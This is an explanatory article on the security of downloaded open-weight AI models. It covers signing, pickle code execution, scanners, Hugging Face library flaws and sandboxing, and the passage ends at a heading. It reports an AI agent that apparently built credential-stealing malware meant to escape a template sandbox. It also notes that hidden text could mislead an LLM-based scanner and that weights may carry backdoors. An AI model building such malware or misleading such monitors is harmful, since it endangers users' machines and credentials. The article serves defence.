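# Running and verifying untrusted AI models: sandboxes, signed releases and their limits

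## What a model release contains and what there is to distrust

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer lets anyone download its trained parameters and run it on their own hardware. Most are released through hubs, websites that distribute model files much as package registries distribute software. Hugging Face runs the largest hub. The chip maker NVIDIA agreed in September 2026 to buy the company for $12.9 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), put Hugging Face's size at more than 3 million models, 18 million users and 200,000 companies. The sale is still pending, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the target.

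Anyone with an account can upload a model to Hugging Face. According to theCUBE Research, about 86% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories (folders that each hold one release) account for 99.2% of all downloads. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, ran 145,000 models that had appeared on three hubs in the spring of 2026 and recorded what each did to the computer. They found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 of those. One gave its author remote control of the victim's machine and had been downloaded 108 times when the researchers caught it, three days after upload. The study covered new uploads, which are not the models most people run. It also detected only harmful activity on the machine, so a model that merely gave wrong answers would have passed.

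### The files and what they do

A release usually consists of several files, together called the model artifact. The weights take up nearly all the space. They are the numbers that training adjusted, billions of them in a modern language model. They can't be used without the configuration, a short text file that describes how they fit together, including the type of model, the number of layers, and the size of the vocabulary. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, the company's Python library, Transformers, reads the configuration, picks the matching model code from its own collection, builds a model of the right shape with random weights, and then overwrites them with the released ones.

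Language models work on numbers, so a release also needs a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token its number in a fixed vocabulary, and turns the model's output back into text. The model has to be used with the same vocabulary it was trained on. If someone swaps two entries, the model receives a different sentence from the one the user typed.

The chat template is the least familiar part of a model release. A language model receives a conversation as one long sequence of tokens, and the template is a small script that adds markers to show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* gives the example of two chat models that need different markers even though they were built on the same base model. A model performs far worse with the wrong markers. The script is written in Jinja, which allows what Hugging Face's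 *Template writing* calls "Python-like code", and it runs each time the program prepares a conversation for the model. It can therefore add text that the user never typed, and developers routinely use it to do so, for instance to describe the tools a model may call.

Some releases also include Python code, because the model's design is too new or unusual to be included in the Transformers library. That code runs on the user's machine with the same access as the user's program. Transformers runs it only if the user turns on `trust_remote_code`, which Hugging Face recommends only for repositories that the user trusts and whose code the user has read. It also recommends specifying an exact revision, since the repository's owner can change the code after the user has read it.

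Pickle, Python's general-purpose storage format, was long the usual format for model weights. Opening a pickle file can run code that its author put there. Safetensors, which Transformers now prefers, prevents this by design because it holds only numbers and their description. GGUF is the format of llama.cpp and most other programs that run models on personal computers. Its specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, requires a single file with everything needed to load the model, stored as a list of named fields followed by the weights. NobodyWho's *whats in a gguf* points out that one of these fields is the chat template, so a download of the weights in this format also includes a script.

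### From the trainer to the user's program

A small company might want to summarise its customers' letters on its own computer so that the letters never leave the building. It chooses a well-known open model with 7 billion parameters. The original release uses two bytes per weight, or about 14 gigabytes in total, but the company's graphics card has only 8 gigabytes of memory. An employee finds a 4-bit GGUF copy on the hub that is between 4 and 5 gigabytes. Nobody at the company has heard of the account offering it, but the file has the right name and the page shows plenty of downloads. The employee downloads the file and opens it in llama.cpp.

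Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, observe that people who run models locally typically use a quantised copy, usually made by someone other than the model's developer. Their sample of 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face came from 61 publishers. Some of these converters are large. A Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research ranks Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantised builds, as the third-largest source of derived models on the hub, behind Qwen and Google.

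Quantising a model means storing each weight less precisely. The converter divides the weights into small blocks, then stores a scale for each block and a whole number for each weight. In the 4-bit case, that number has only 16 possible values. Multiplying it by the block's scale gives roughly the original weight. Because the quantised copy contains different bytes, the developer's hashes and signatures for the original will not match it.

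Someone could have altered the company's file at any stage, starting at the developer's premises. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, cite the intern who sabotaged internal models at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Sabotage that early happens before the weights are signed, so the developer would unknowingly sign the damaged version. An attacker might also intercept the transfer from the developer to the hub or from the hub to the user, break into the hub, or, more easily, steal the password of the account that uploads the model.

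The quantiser has more freedom than anyone else in the chain, because the job is to rewrite the weights, and the same person can also change the tokenizer or the chat template. An honest quantiser who starts from a tampered original will unknowingly pass the tampering on. The quantiser also fills in the GGUF fields for the model's author and the person who quantised it. Both fields are plain text, and whoever makes the file can type any name into them. The company may well find the famous developer's name in its file, but the name is not evidence of where the file came from.

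The last stage is the company's own disk, where an intruder or a disgruntled employee could replace the file months after the download. Gan and Ghodsi therefore want users to check a model every time it loads, but this can be slow. They report that hashing GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds, and the company's model is more than four times as large.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

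The tools for detecting such changes are older than AI. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the hash or digest. Suppose a laboratory publishes a file that contains only the five letters "hello". With SHA-256, a common hash function, the file's hash begins 2cf24dba. Capitalizing the first letter produces a completely different hash, which begins 185f8db3. With a sound hash function, nobody can in practice find two different files that have the same hash. A user who gets "hello" from a stranger can therefore check whether it is the same file the laboratory published by computing its hash and comparing it with the one on the laboratory's website.

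This works only if the user has the right hash to compare with. An attacker who can replace a file on a web page can often replace the hash printed beside it. A signature removes this weakness. The laboratory creates two linked keys, a private one that it keeps secret and a public one that it gives to everybody. It uses the private key to sign the hash of its file. The user computes the hash of the downloaded file and checks the signature with the public key. If the laboratory signed "hello", the check succeeds for that file but fails if it has been changed to "Hello", and nobody without the private key can make a signature that would pass.

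The user now has to know that the public key really is the laboratory's, since an attacker can also create a pair of keys and put the laboratory's name on them. The user can check this with a certificate, a signed statement from an organisation they already rely on that the key belongs to the laboratory. Traditionally, a publisher guards one private key for years. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes a different method, used by Sigstore, a free set of signing services. The publisher logs in with an existing account, receives a certificate that soon expires, signs, and leaves an entry in a public log. Google recommends this method for models because, it says, the average developer does not want to look after keys.

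The procedure for a model is the same, but with more files. The publisher lists every file and its hash in a manifest, then signs the manifest. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), an open format, specifies how to do this.

### Five questions that need separate answers

People who ask whether they can trust a model usually have several things in mind at once. For the company and its GGUF file they are these:

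- Are these the bytes that the publisher released? (integrity)
- Who is the publisher? (identity)
- What process produced the bytes, and from what? (provenance, and for a copy, derivation)
- What can they do to the company's computer? (safe loading and isolation)
- How will the model behave once it runs? (behaviour)

A yes to one of these questions does not mean a yes to the next. If the company computes the hash of its file and it matches the hash on the hub's page, the company has an undamaged copy of what the unknown account uploaded, but it has learned nothing about the account.

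If the account instead signs its files and the certificate names a real person, users know who made the copy but not whether it is faithful. Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest quantiser can validly sign a copy containing a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only on a chosen trigger). *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* notes that when a publisher uploads one signed file to two sites, the signature is identical on both, so a user cannot tell from it which site distributed the file.

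Verifying how the bytes were produced is harder still. The company could in principle repeat the quantisation and compare the results, but Liu and Tsai found that publishers rarely disclose enough to do this. Nobody can check the training this way. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) explain in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that a second training run does not produce the same bytes as the first, so a matching hash is no evidence that the weights came from the documented procedure.

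A model release can harm the machine or contain a model that behaves badly, and either can happen without the other. A pickle file can install spyware and then load a model that answers every question well. A safetensors file cannot run code when it opens, but its weights may still contain a backdoor. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish trained artifacts such as weights, whose behaviour nobody can infer by inspection, from artifacts such as scripts and templates, whose effects a person can work out by reading them. Someone at the company could read through the chat template in an afternoon.

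Signing a model in training and verifying it before every use detects tampering between those steps, which is the purpose of Google's software library for signing models. But Google claimed too much when it announced the library. It argued that if the training infrastructure is sound, signing and verifying a model in this way "guarantees that each model user can trust the model". Sound infrastructure can still train a model on poisoned data, and the resulting model will have a valid signature.

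Many developers do not seem to check even where a model came from. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched open-source code for 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged as unsafe, and found 3,757 of them in use in more than 5,000 projects. They then looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 of the Python files that mention these models, and none of the patterns included code to verify where the model came from. Some developers may have checked a model by hand before writing the code that loads it, which would leave no trace in the source. But a manual check covers only the file that was on the hub at the time, and unless the code also pins the revision or the hash, the next download may bring a different file.

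## Safe loading: when opening a model file runs code

To load a model, a program rebuilds it in memory from the files in the release. With some file formats the program only copies numbers into place, but with others it follows instructions that the file's author wrote. These instructions can do anything the user could do on that machine, such as read saved passwords or install software. A repository can also contain Python files for the loading library to run. In both cases, the code runs while the model is loading, before it produces any output.

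### Why a pickle file can run code

Pickle became popular because it can store almost any Python object, which it does by storing the steps for rebuilding the object. As Kellas, Li and colleagues explain in *PICKLEBALL* (2025), a pickle file is a sequence of short instructions, or opcodes, which Python carries out one by one on a built-in virtual machine. The machine keeps its intermediate results on a stack, a pile from which it takes the newest item first. Most opcodes do routine work, such as putting a number on the stack or adding an item to a list. The dangerous ones import and call functions. An import opcode names a Python function, which the machine finds and puts on the stack. A later opcode makes the machine take the function and its arguments off the stack, call the function, and put the result back. When the instructions end, the item on top of the stack is the finished object.

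Legitimate files need these opcodes too. Suppose a library has its own type of tensor (a grid of numbers, the form in which weights are stored) that only its function `read_weights_to_tensor` can rebuild. The pickle then contains the function's name, the name of the file with the numbers, and an instruction to call the function. But pickle lets a file name any function, so an attacker can name the one that passes commands to the operating system and supply any command as its argument. The rest of the file can then load a working model, so the user notices nothing.

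Security researchers have warned since 2011 that loading a pickle file can run code, and they have found pickles on Hugging Face that steal credentials or give a stranger control of the machine. Because the code runs during loading, a user who wants to check a file's hash or signature has to do so before opening it.

Pickle is still common despite safer formats. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle files in 44.9% of them. Many of these also offered the weights in safetensors, but pickle-only repositories still drew more than 400 million downloads a month. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, found pickle in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories dating from July 2025 to June 2026. They counted only new repositories, whereas Kellas and colleagues counted popular ones of any age. The figures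 suggest that most new releases avoid pickle, while many of the older models people rely on still use it.

Even a recent language model can come with a pickle file, which can run code when loaded. The developers of Llama 4 and Qwen 3 released them as safetensors, but Kellas and colleagues found that some people who train these models further and upload the result include a pickle file containing their training settings.

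### Python code in the repository

Transformers runs a repository's Python files only if the user turns on `trust_remote_code`. Developers include such files when a model's design is new and a configuration file can't describe it. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) give examples in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, such as a new way of computing attention (the step in which a language model relates each word to the others) or of keeping track of word order. Without the developer's code, every user would have to program the design themselves. The paper cites DeepSeek-R1, a language model whose repository includes a Python file that defines its configuration.

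The configuration lists the Python files that define the model. If the user has turned on the setting, Transformers downloads and imports those files, and importing a Python file runs it. The code runs before the library reads any weights.

Siddiq and colleagues collected around 45,000 repositories with custom code from five hubs, so a company that refuses all such code gives up many models. They describe how an attacker could copy a good model, add harmful code and upload the result as an improved version, or take over a respected developer's account and change the code there. The takeover is harder to guard against because the people who trusted that developer have already turned the setting on. Pinning the revision helps, because their program then keeps using the code they read.

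### Formats that hold only data

The most direct defence is a file format that contains no instructions. A safetensors file begins with a short description of each tensor (its name, shape, number type and position in the file), followed by the numbers. Hugging Face introduced the format in September 2022, and Kellas and colleagues note that independent auditors have since examined it. An attacker who controls every byte of such a file can change the numbers, and so the model's behaviour, but cannot name a function for the loader to call, as they could in a pickle file.

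That guarantee covers only the safetensors file and assumes that the program reading it has no serious bugs. Any program that reads files may have a bug that a malformed file can exploit. The repository also has a configuration and perhaps Python code. It may include a pickle copy of the same weights, as Meta's Llama 3.1 did. Some publishers keep these copies for older programs.

Formats that avoid pickle can still be dangerous. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) studied Keras, a library for building neural networks, and Skops, a library for sharing simpler statistical models. Both libraries' formats store a description of the whole model as JSON, a plain-text way of writing lists and named values. JSON cannot run, but the description contains the names of Python classes and functions, which the library looks up and calls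 to rebuild the model, much as happens when a pickle is loaded.

In the two libraries, the researchers found six flaws that let a model's author run arbitrary code. The Keras flaws let an attacker bypass a setting called "safe mode". Keras's developers responded to one by accepting names only from a short list of trusted modules, but the researchers found functions in those modules that could do similar harm. The developers later fixed all the reported Keras flaws. Even so, Google's security team told the researchers that "models are code" and that it no longer regarded safe mode as a security boundary.

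That remark fits Keras better than safetensors. A file is more dangerous the more it can make the loader do. A table of numbers can make it do very little, but a description of an arbitrary model can make it do a great deal, whatever format it is written in. Users may not see this difference, and a reassuring name can mislead them. Digregorio and colleagues ran a small survey of 53 people who load or share models. On average, they rated their comfort with loading a shared Keras model at 4.5 out of 10 with safe mode off and 7.8 with it on. The number who worried about the model running code fell from 44 to 8.

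### Restricted loaders

Some models exist only as pickles. A user can open one with a loader that carries out only some of its instructions. PyTorch, the library in which developers build most models, has such a loader, called `weights_only`, and has used it by default since version 2.6. The loader has an allow-list of functions and classes that a pickle may import, which covers those needed to rebuild tensors and simple values. If a file names anything else, loading stops with an error. This blocks the call to the operating system described above, and would block a previously unseen attack in the same way.

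The default list also blocks some legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 of the most popular pickle-only repositories and found that 219 of them (15.4%) contained a model it blocked. Their abstract describes this as 15% of all popular models in pickle format, but the sample excluded repositories that also offer another format. The 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in one month.

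When popular models fail to load, library developers come under pressure to turn the restriction off, as the developers of Flair, a library for analysing text, did. One Flair model, which finds the names of people and places, has been downloaded more than a million times. PyTorch's loader doesn't protect anyone who loads this model through Flair, and Hugging Face warns on the model's page that some of its imports look suspicious. Kellas and colleagues inspected the file by hand and found it harmless, but few users could do the same.

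PickleBall makes a separate allow-list for each library. A user who loads a Flair model already trusts Flair's own code, and that code shows what a Flair model normally contains. PickleBall starts from the source code of the model's class and notes the type of every part of the model. It then reads the code for those types, and repeats this until it finds no new ones. This produces one list of what a file may import, with 1,186 entries for Flair, and another of the functions it may call, with 62. A file can create an empty object from a class on the first list, but it can call only the functions on the second.

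Reading Python code does not reveal everything a program may do, so the lists have gaps. If a file imports something not on them, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and raises an error only if the program later tries to use it. This lets many benign models load, because the missing item is often left over from training and isn't needed to run the model.

Kellas and colleagues tested the two loaders on 84 malicious models and 252 harmless ones from 16 libraries. Both loaders blocked every malicious model. PickleBall loaded 201 of the harmless ones (79.8%) and PyTorch's loader 157 (62.3%). The difference came almost entirely from four libraries: Flair, PyAnnote (which processes recorded speech) and two versions of YOLO (which finds objects in images). PyTorch's loader opened none of the models from these four and every model from the other twelve. PickleBall opened 17 of the 18 Flair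 models and 10 of the 14 PyAnnote models, a real improvement for a company that works with speech, but only 19 of the 63 YOLO models.

The perfect score against malicious models is weaker evidence than it looks. Researchers had found 82 of the 84 files by running scanners over Hugging Face, so the attackers behind them had not avoided the scanners, let alone tried to defeat a restricted loader. Qin and colleagues later tested one of the 84 and found it harmless. A determined attacker might still build something harmful out of permitted functions. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack on either loader but did not rule one out. Still, an allow-list's mistakes usually block safe models, which the user notices at once.

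Digregorio and colleagues also point out that a "weights only" file is useless without code that defines the model. If that code comes from the same untrusted source, the risk moves from the weights file to the code.

### Scanners

A scanner inspects a file before anyone loads it. Most scanners identify the functions that a pickle would import and compare them with a list of known dangerous or known safe ones. Hugging Face runs several scanners on every upload and shows the most serious finding as a label on the file.

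Judging a function by its name causes false alarms, because many functions have both good and bad uses. Python's `getattr`, for instance, fetches a named part of an object. An attacker can use it to reach something dangerous, but loading a YOLO model also uses it to rebuild the model. Among the popular new repositories that Qin and colleagues studied, Hugging Face had labelled 21 pickle files "unsafe", most of them YOLO models. The researchers inspected all 21 and found nothing malicious.

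Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, examines what a file would do with each function. It uses the normal loading library to find the pickle inside the download, then works through the opcodes without running the risky ones, and records which function each would have called and with what arguments. It drops the routine steps and passes the rest to a language model, which judges whether the file is rebuilding a model or doing something else. They tested DITTO and three established scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. The error rates below cover only the files that each scanner could process.

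| Scanner | Files processed | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

PickleScan's zero therefore makes it look better than it is. The three older scanners couldn't process any of the seven malicious samples in an earlier trial, and those samples later went into this benchmark. Fickling's result comes from an allow-list so short that almost every real model uses something not on it.

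DITTO did far better than the others, but it had some advantages. The researchers built the benchmark themselves, and part of it consists of files on which Hugging Face's scanners had given no result or a wrong one. The results also depend on the language model, which was a version of DeepSeek for the figures in the table. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DITTO made no mistakes, but with GPT-4.1 nano it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that ran a harmless command. An attacker could also hide text in a file to mislead the language model. Qin and colleagues tried this in a preliminary test and DITTO still caught the attack, but they accept that a more skilful attempt might succeed.

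Other tests of the older tools gave similar results. In the PickleBall study, ModelScan missed 9 of the 84 malicious models and flagged 16 of the 252 harmless ones. ModelTracer, which opens the file and monitors certain requests to the operating system, raised no false alarms but missed 40 of the malicious models. It did not treat reading or writing files as suspicious, so it missed models that did only that. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan and Nambiar, 2026) reports that malicious pickles can evade ten current scanners and four model hubs.

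False alarms matter more on a hub than in a benchmark. Almost 9% of the files in Qin and colleagues' test were malicious, whereas Ali and Case found about one malicious model in 2,600 on Hugging Face. If pickles were malicious at that rate, PickleScan would flag roughly 750 harmless files for each real attack, and DITTO would flag about 18. Users are unlikely to investigate 750 warnings to find one attack, and after many false alarms they will probably ignore the next warning.

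A "Safe" label can also be misleading. With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded two malicious Skops files, and the hub labelled both "Safe" even though none of its scanners supported the format. In their survey, 39 of the 53 respondents said a hub with scanners would make them more comfortable loading a shared model.

### Safe weights, unsafe loading

On the evidence so far, a careful user of Transformers would choose a safetensors release and leave `trust_remote_code` off. The weights then contain no executable instructions, and the library should ignore any Python code that the model's author supplies. Many companies require both precautions. But in 2026 researchers found several flaws in Hugging Face's own libraries that made these precautions fail.

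Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated remote code execution in HuggingFace transformers via config injection* describes a flaw in the Transformers library. The library copied every field of a model's configuration file into its own settings, including an internal setting that users were not supposed to control. That setting could point to a repository of optional Python code for speeding up the model. By filling in the field, an attacker could make the library download and run code from any repository they chose. This happened without warning the user, whatever format the weights were in. Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 5.3.0, in March 2026, about six months after the flaw first appeared.

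Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of the vulnerable versions over those months. Far fewer people were at risk, because the attack worked only if the user had also installed the optional `kernels` package, which had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period, and then loaded a malicious model. But Pluto Security notes that `kernels` is a normal part of setups that run models on graphics processors, and these setups are often company servers with valuable credentials on them. Nearly three months after the fix was released, vulnerable versions still made up around 23% of weekly downloads.

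A second flaw in Transformers affected LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, reports that version 5.2.0 of the library read the remote-code setting from the model's configuration file for part of the loading, even when the user had turned remote code off. An attacker could therefore turn it back on through that file.

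Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, reported related flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators and similar models. According to Mascellino in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (2026), the library has roughly seven million downloads a month, and all the flaws arose because it checked for custom code in one step and loaded the code in another. In one case, the check missed a file that the loader then ran. In another, an attacker could change the repository in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the two steps. In a third, the library skipped the check when the user loaded a copy already on disk. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in version 0.38.0, on May 1, by moving the check to the step that loads the code.

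These were programming errors, and updating the library removes them. Safetensors could not have prevented any of the attacks, because each came through the configuration or code files. A safe format therefore makes only the weights file safe to load, and only when a sound program reads it.

An attack in November 2026 showed the same risk without relying on a flaw in the library. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) recounts an investigation by the security company JFrog. On November 24, a new account uploaded what looked like a version of Llama 3.2, with three ways to run code. The configuration pointed to the attacker's Python files, two pickle files contained the same harmful program, and the chat template included code meant to escape the restricted environment in which Transformers runs such templates. The program collected passwords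 and access keys and uploaded them to the attacker's own Hugging Face repository. JFrog concluded that an AI agent had built it. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on itself and published its own keys.

PyTorch's restricted loader would have blocked the pickles, and Transformers would have blocked the template. Five hours later, the same account uploaded a second model that contained no weights. Its only malicious part was the Python code, so scanners had no pickle to find, and Hugging Face showed no warning. A rule that accepts only safetensors weights would have had no weights file to reject. The model endangered only users who turned on `trust_remote_code` for an unknown account. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

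The small company with the GGUF file is less exposed than a user of Transformers. Its program, llama.cpp, does not import Python files from a model's repository, so attacks through `trust_remote_code` do not work against it. A serious bug in how llama.cpp reads a stranger's file could still put the company at risk, and the file still contains a chat template. Users of Transformers need to use the data-only format, refuse remote code and keep the library up to date. Even all three measures would not have protected someone who loaded a malicious model in the months before the March fix. The damage would have depended on what the loading program could reach, such as cloud credentials in the same account or an open connection to the internet.

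## Isolation: running an unknown model in a sandbox

An unknown model file may be malicious, and the program that opens it may have a bug. Isolation means running both in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach. Harmful code may still run there, but there is little it can steal or damage.

If the small company opened its GGUF file without a sandbox and the file took over llama.cpp, the attacker could reach:

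- the files on the computer, including the customers' letters
- credentials, such as the passwords and cloud access keys that other programs have saved there
- the network, to send out whatever the code had found
- the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the memory, the disk and every other program
- the graphics processor, through a driver that runs inside the kernel

A sandbox can block all access to files, credentials and the network, but a program still needs the kernel to run. Its requests to the kernel, such as to open a file or allocate memory, are called system calls. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, attackers who break out of a sandbox most often exploit a bug in how the kernel handles these calls. Sandboxes therefore differ mainly in how well they shield the kernel.

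The same file can be nearly harmless in one place and very dangerous in another. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (Brandes, 2026) rates outside software from 0 to 3 by the authority it receives where it runs. A package that runs in a disposable sandbox scores 1, and the same package scores 3 if a live service is built on it. The company can't find out much about the account that uploaded its model, but it can decide how much authority the model gets.

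### Why a data-only file still needs a sandbox

A GGUF file contains no Python code, but llama.cpp still has to read it. llama.cpp is written in C and C++, where a faulty program can write past the end of the memory it has reserved. The start of a GGUF file gives the number of tensors and their sizes. If a program uses a false number without checking it, it may reserve too little memory and then overwrite adjacent memory as it loads the rest of the file. An attacker can sometimes use this to run code.

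Intruder, a site that tracks software vulnerabilities, lists a flaw of this type in llama.cpp. The developers had fixed a similar bug in the same source file but missed some cases, so a malicious model could still write at least 528 bytes past the end of the reserved memory. They have since fixed that too. *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) reports ten flaws in llama.cpp, some in the code that reads GGUF files. Five were still unpatched on June 1, 2026.

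The security policies of the main programs recommend isolating untrusted models. llama.cpp's *Security Policy* tells users to "always execute untrusted models within a secure, isolated environment", such as a container or a virtual machine, because no reliable method exists to detect a malicious model. Its developers do not treat the dangers covered by this advice as vulnerabilities in llama.cpp, so users are responsible for them. PyTorch's *Security Policy* recommends a sandbox because "models are programs", and adds that users should not give an untrusted model sensitive data even inside one.

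Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, has a more detailed rule. Its *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* treat the software that runs a model like any other code in a memory-unsafe language, so it must run in a sandbox if it processes complicated data, such as images, from an untrusted source. If Chrome can verify where the model came from, its developers may assume that the model is as safe as the rest of the browser's code. Whether it needs a sandbox then depends only on what the model does and what data it receives. The company cannot verify its model's origin, so it has no basis for that assumption.

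### From a restricted process to a separate machine

The table lists sandboxes roughly from weakest to strongest. The approximate start-up times come from Wang and Zheng (2026), who present their own sandbox in *Sandlock*.

| Sandbox | What an attacker must break to get out | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | The host's kernel, through the system calls that remain open | 6 ms (Sandlock) |
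| Container | The host's kernel | 300 ms (Docker) |
| User-space kernel | The substitute kernel, then the host's kernel | 200 ms (gVisor) |
| MicroVM | The software that runs the virtual machine | 100 ms (Firecracker) |
| Separate machine without a network | Nothing shared; someone must carry data across | Not measured |

A restricted process is an ordinary program that has given up some of its rights, and the kernel refuses any request that needs them. Llamafile, a program built on llama.cpp, works this way on Linux. According to Mozilla.ai's *Security*, its server gives up the right to open outbound connections, write files or start other programs. An attacker who took over the server could read the customers' letters but could not send them anywhere. By default the server can still read any file its user can, though an option limits it to the folders that hold the weights. On Windows and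 macOS, llamafile logs a notice and runs without these restrictions.

Llamafile can also pack the program and the model into a single file. A stranger who distributes such a file could have removed its restrictions, so Mozilla.ai suggests opening it in a virtual machine. Sandlock avoids this problem by restricting a program from outside. Wang and Zheng report that Sandlock adds about 5 milliseconds to start-up and does not measurably slow Redis, a widely used database. Sandlock is not meant to stop attacks on kernel flaws, so a program can escape by exploiting a single kernel bug.

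A container gives a program its own view of the files, the network and the other running programs. The program still uses the host's kernel, so it runs at close to full speed but can escape through a kernel bug. Moore and Zenla (2025), in *Goldilocks Isolation*, blame the shared kernel for frequent container escapes. They work for Edera, which sells an alternative, but others with different products agree. The security company Wiz, for example, writes that "containers are not a strong security barrier" and wants at least one stronger layer, such as a virtual machine, around any untrusted workload.

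A user-space kernel is a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program. gVisor, the best-known one, handles the sandboxed program's system calls itself and makes only a small set of requests to the real kernel. An attacker has to find one bug in gVisor and another in the part of the real kernel that those requests can reach. According to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, the extra work mainly slows down programs that make many system calls and do little else, such as fast databases. After engineers at the Chinese company Ant worked to remove the bottlenecks, 70% of the applications they ran on gVisor lost less than 1% of their speed and another 25% lost less than 3% (gVisor, 2021).

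gVisor should slow a language model less than it slows most programs, because the model spends most of its time on arithmetic. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a deployment in healthcare, found that gVisor made reading a file from start to end 20% to 40% slower and added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection. The company would notice the slower reads when llama.cpp loads its 4 or 5 gigabytes of weights, but not while the model summarises a letter.

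A virtual machine has its own kernel. Code that takes over that kernel must still break the hypervisor, the software that divides the real machine, or one of the virtual devices that stand in for a disk or a network card, to get out of the virtual machine. A microVM such as Firecracker is a virtual machine with very few of these devices, so an attacker has fewer to target. But a microVM is not always safer than gVisor. gVisor's developers point out that the code imitating a device can be more complicated than a system call. Moore and Zenla, who favour virtual machines, note that Firecracker relies on a part of the Linux kernel, and that researchers have attacked the host's kernel through it.

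Published comparisons of virtual machines and containers do not entirely agree on start-up time. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), on the system in which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trains its agents, reports that microVMs start more slowly than containers and use more memory. In Wang and Zheng's figures, Firecracker starts three times as fast as Docker. The two comparisons probably cover different steps, since starting a container can include preparing its files as well as launching the program. The difference hardly matters to a company that starts the sandbox once and leaves the model loaded all day. It matters more for AI agents that launch dozens of short commands a minute, which is the use Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock for.

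The slowdown from a virtual machine is also small. Moore and Zenla cite 5% as the lowest figure from earlier studies, and they measured 2.14% for the processor with Edera. Price can be a larger obstacle, because most rented cloud machines are themselves virtual machines and many cannot host another one. When Moore and Zenla wrote, a whole physical server from Amazon cost more than $4 an hour, while the smallest virtual one cost less than a cent. Some virtual machines are also awkward to use. *SideKernel* (2026) ran 23 tests of what an AI coding agent could do inside five sandboxes on a Mac. Two of the sandboxes, including the paper's own, passed 19 tests, and the other three passed 12.

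The strongest option is a separate computer that has never held anything valuable and has no network connection. It runs the model at full speed, and even an attacker with full control of it has no network path to the company's other machines. However, someone has to carry letters to it and summaries back, perhaps on a memory stick, and malicious code could travel back the same way.

### How the graphics processor weakens isolation

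Using a graphics processor hardly changes this runtime overhead, but it weakens the sandbox's protection. The sandbox has to let the program send requests to the processor's driver, because the program can't operate the processor directly. The driver is a large, complicated piece of software from the chip's maker that runs inside the host's kernel.

gVisor normally handles every system call itself. For NVIDIA's processors it makes an exception and copies permitted requests straight to the driver on the host. gVisor's *GPU Support* reports that this costs almost no speed but makes gVisor "much less effective" against flaws in the driver. It blocks requests for driver features it does not support, and it still protects the host from ordinary kernel bugs. Llamafile has no such middle course. Its restrictions would block the driver, so it drops all of them when it uses a graphics processor, which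 Mozilla.ai describes as the common case in production.

Another weak point of containers is the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, the software that connects a container to the driver. It runs some of its code on the host with full administrator rights. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a flaw in that step, CVE-2025-23266, that let a malicious container take complete control of the host. An attacker needed only three lines of build instructions for the container and a small malicious file. A year earlier, Wiz had disclosed a similar flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2024-0132. A fully updated kernel would not have stopped either attack, because both flaws were in the toolkit.

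Wiz considered shared cloud services most at risk because one customer could have read or altered the data and models of every other customer on the same machine. Its researchers reported the 2025 flaw that May, and NVIDIA published a fix in July. An assessment in MITRE's public record of the flaw, dated three days after the fix, rated the possible technical impact "total" but listed no known attacks.

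The 2025 attack came through the container image, the package of files from which a container starts. A weights file alone could not have triggered it, so a company could have avoided this flaw by building its own image and adding only the stranger's weights, instead of running a stranger's ready-made image. The underlying weakness remains, because some component has to connect the sandbox to the hardware. NVIDIA's *Security Considerations* state that its driver containers and toolkit need elevated privileges on the host, for example to load parts of the driver into the kernel. Anyone who relies on them has to install NVIDIA's security updates promptly, whatever sandbox they use.

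A user can give the whole graphics processor to a virtual machine, which then runs its own driver instead of sharing the host's. A flaw in that driver would first endanger the virtual machine's kernel rather than the host's. Someone who only wants to inspect a model can run it without the graphics processor and accept slower answers.

### Opening the company's file step by step

The company can combine these methods for its 4-bit model.

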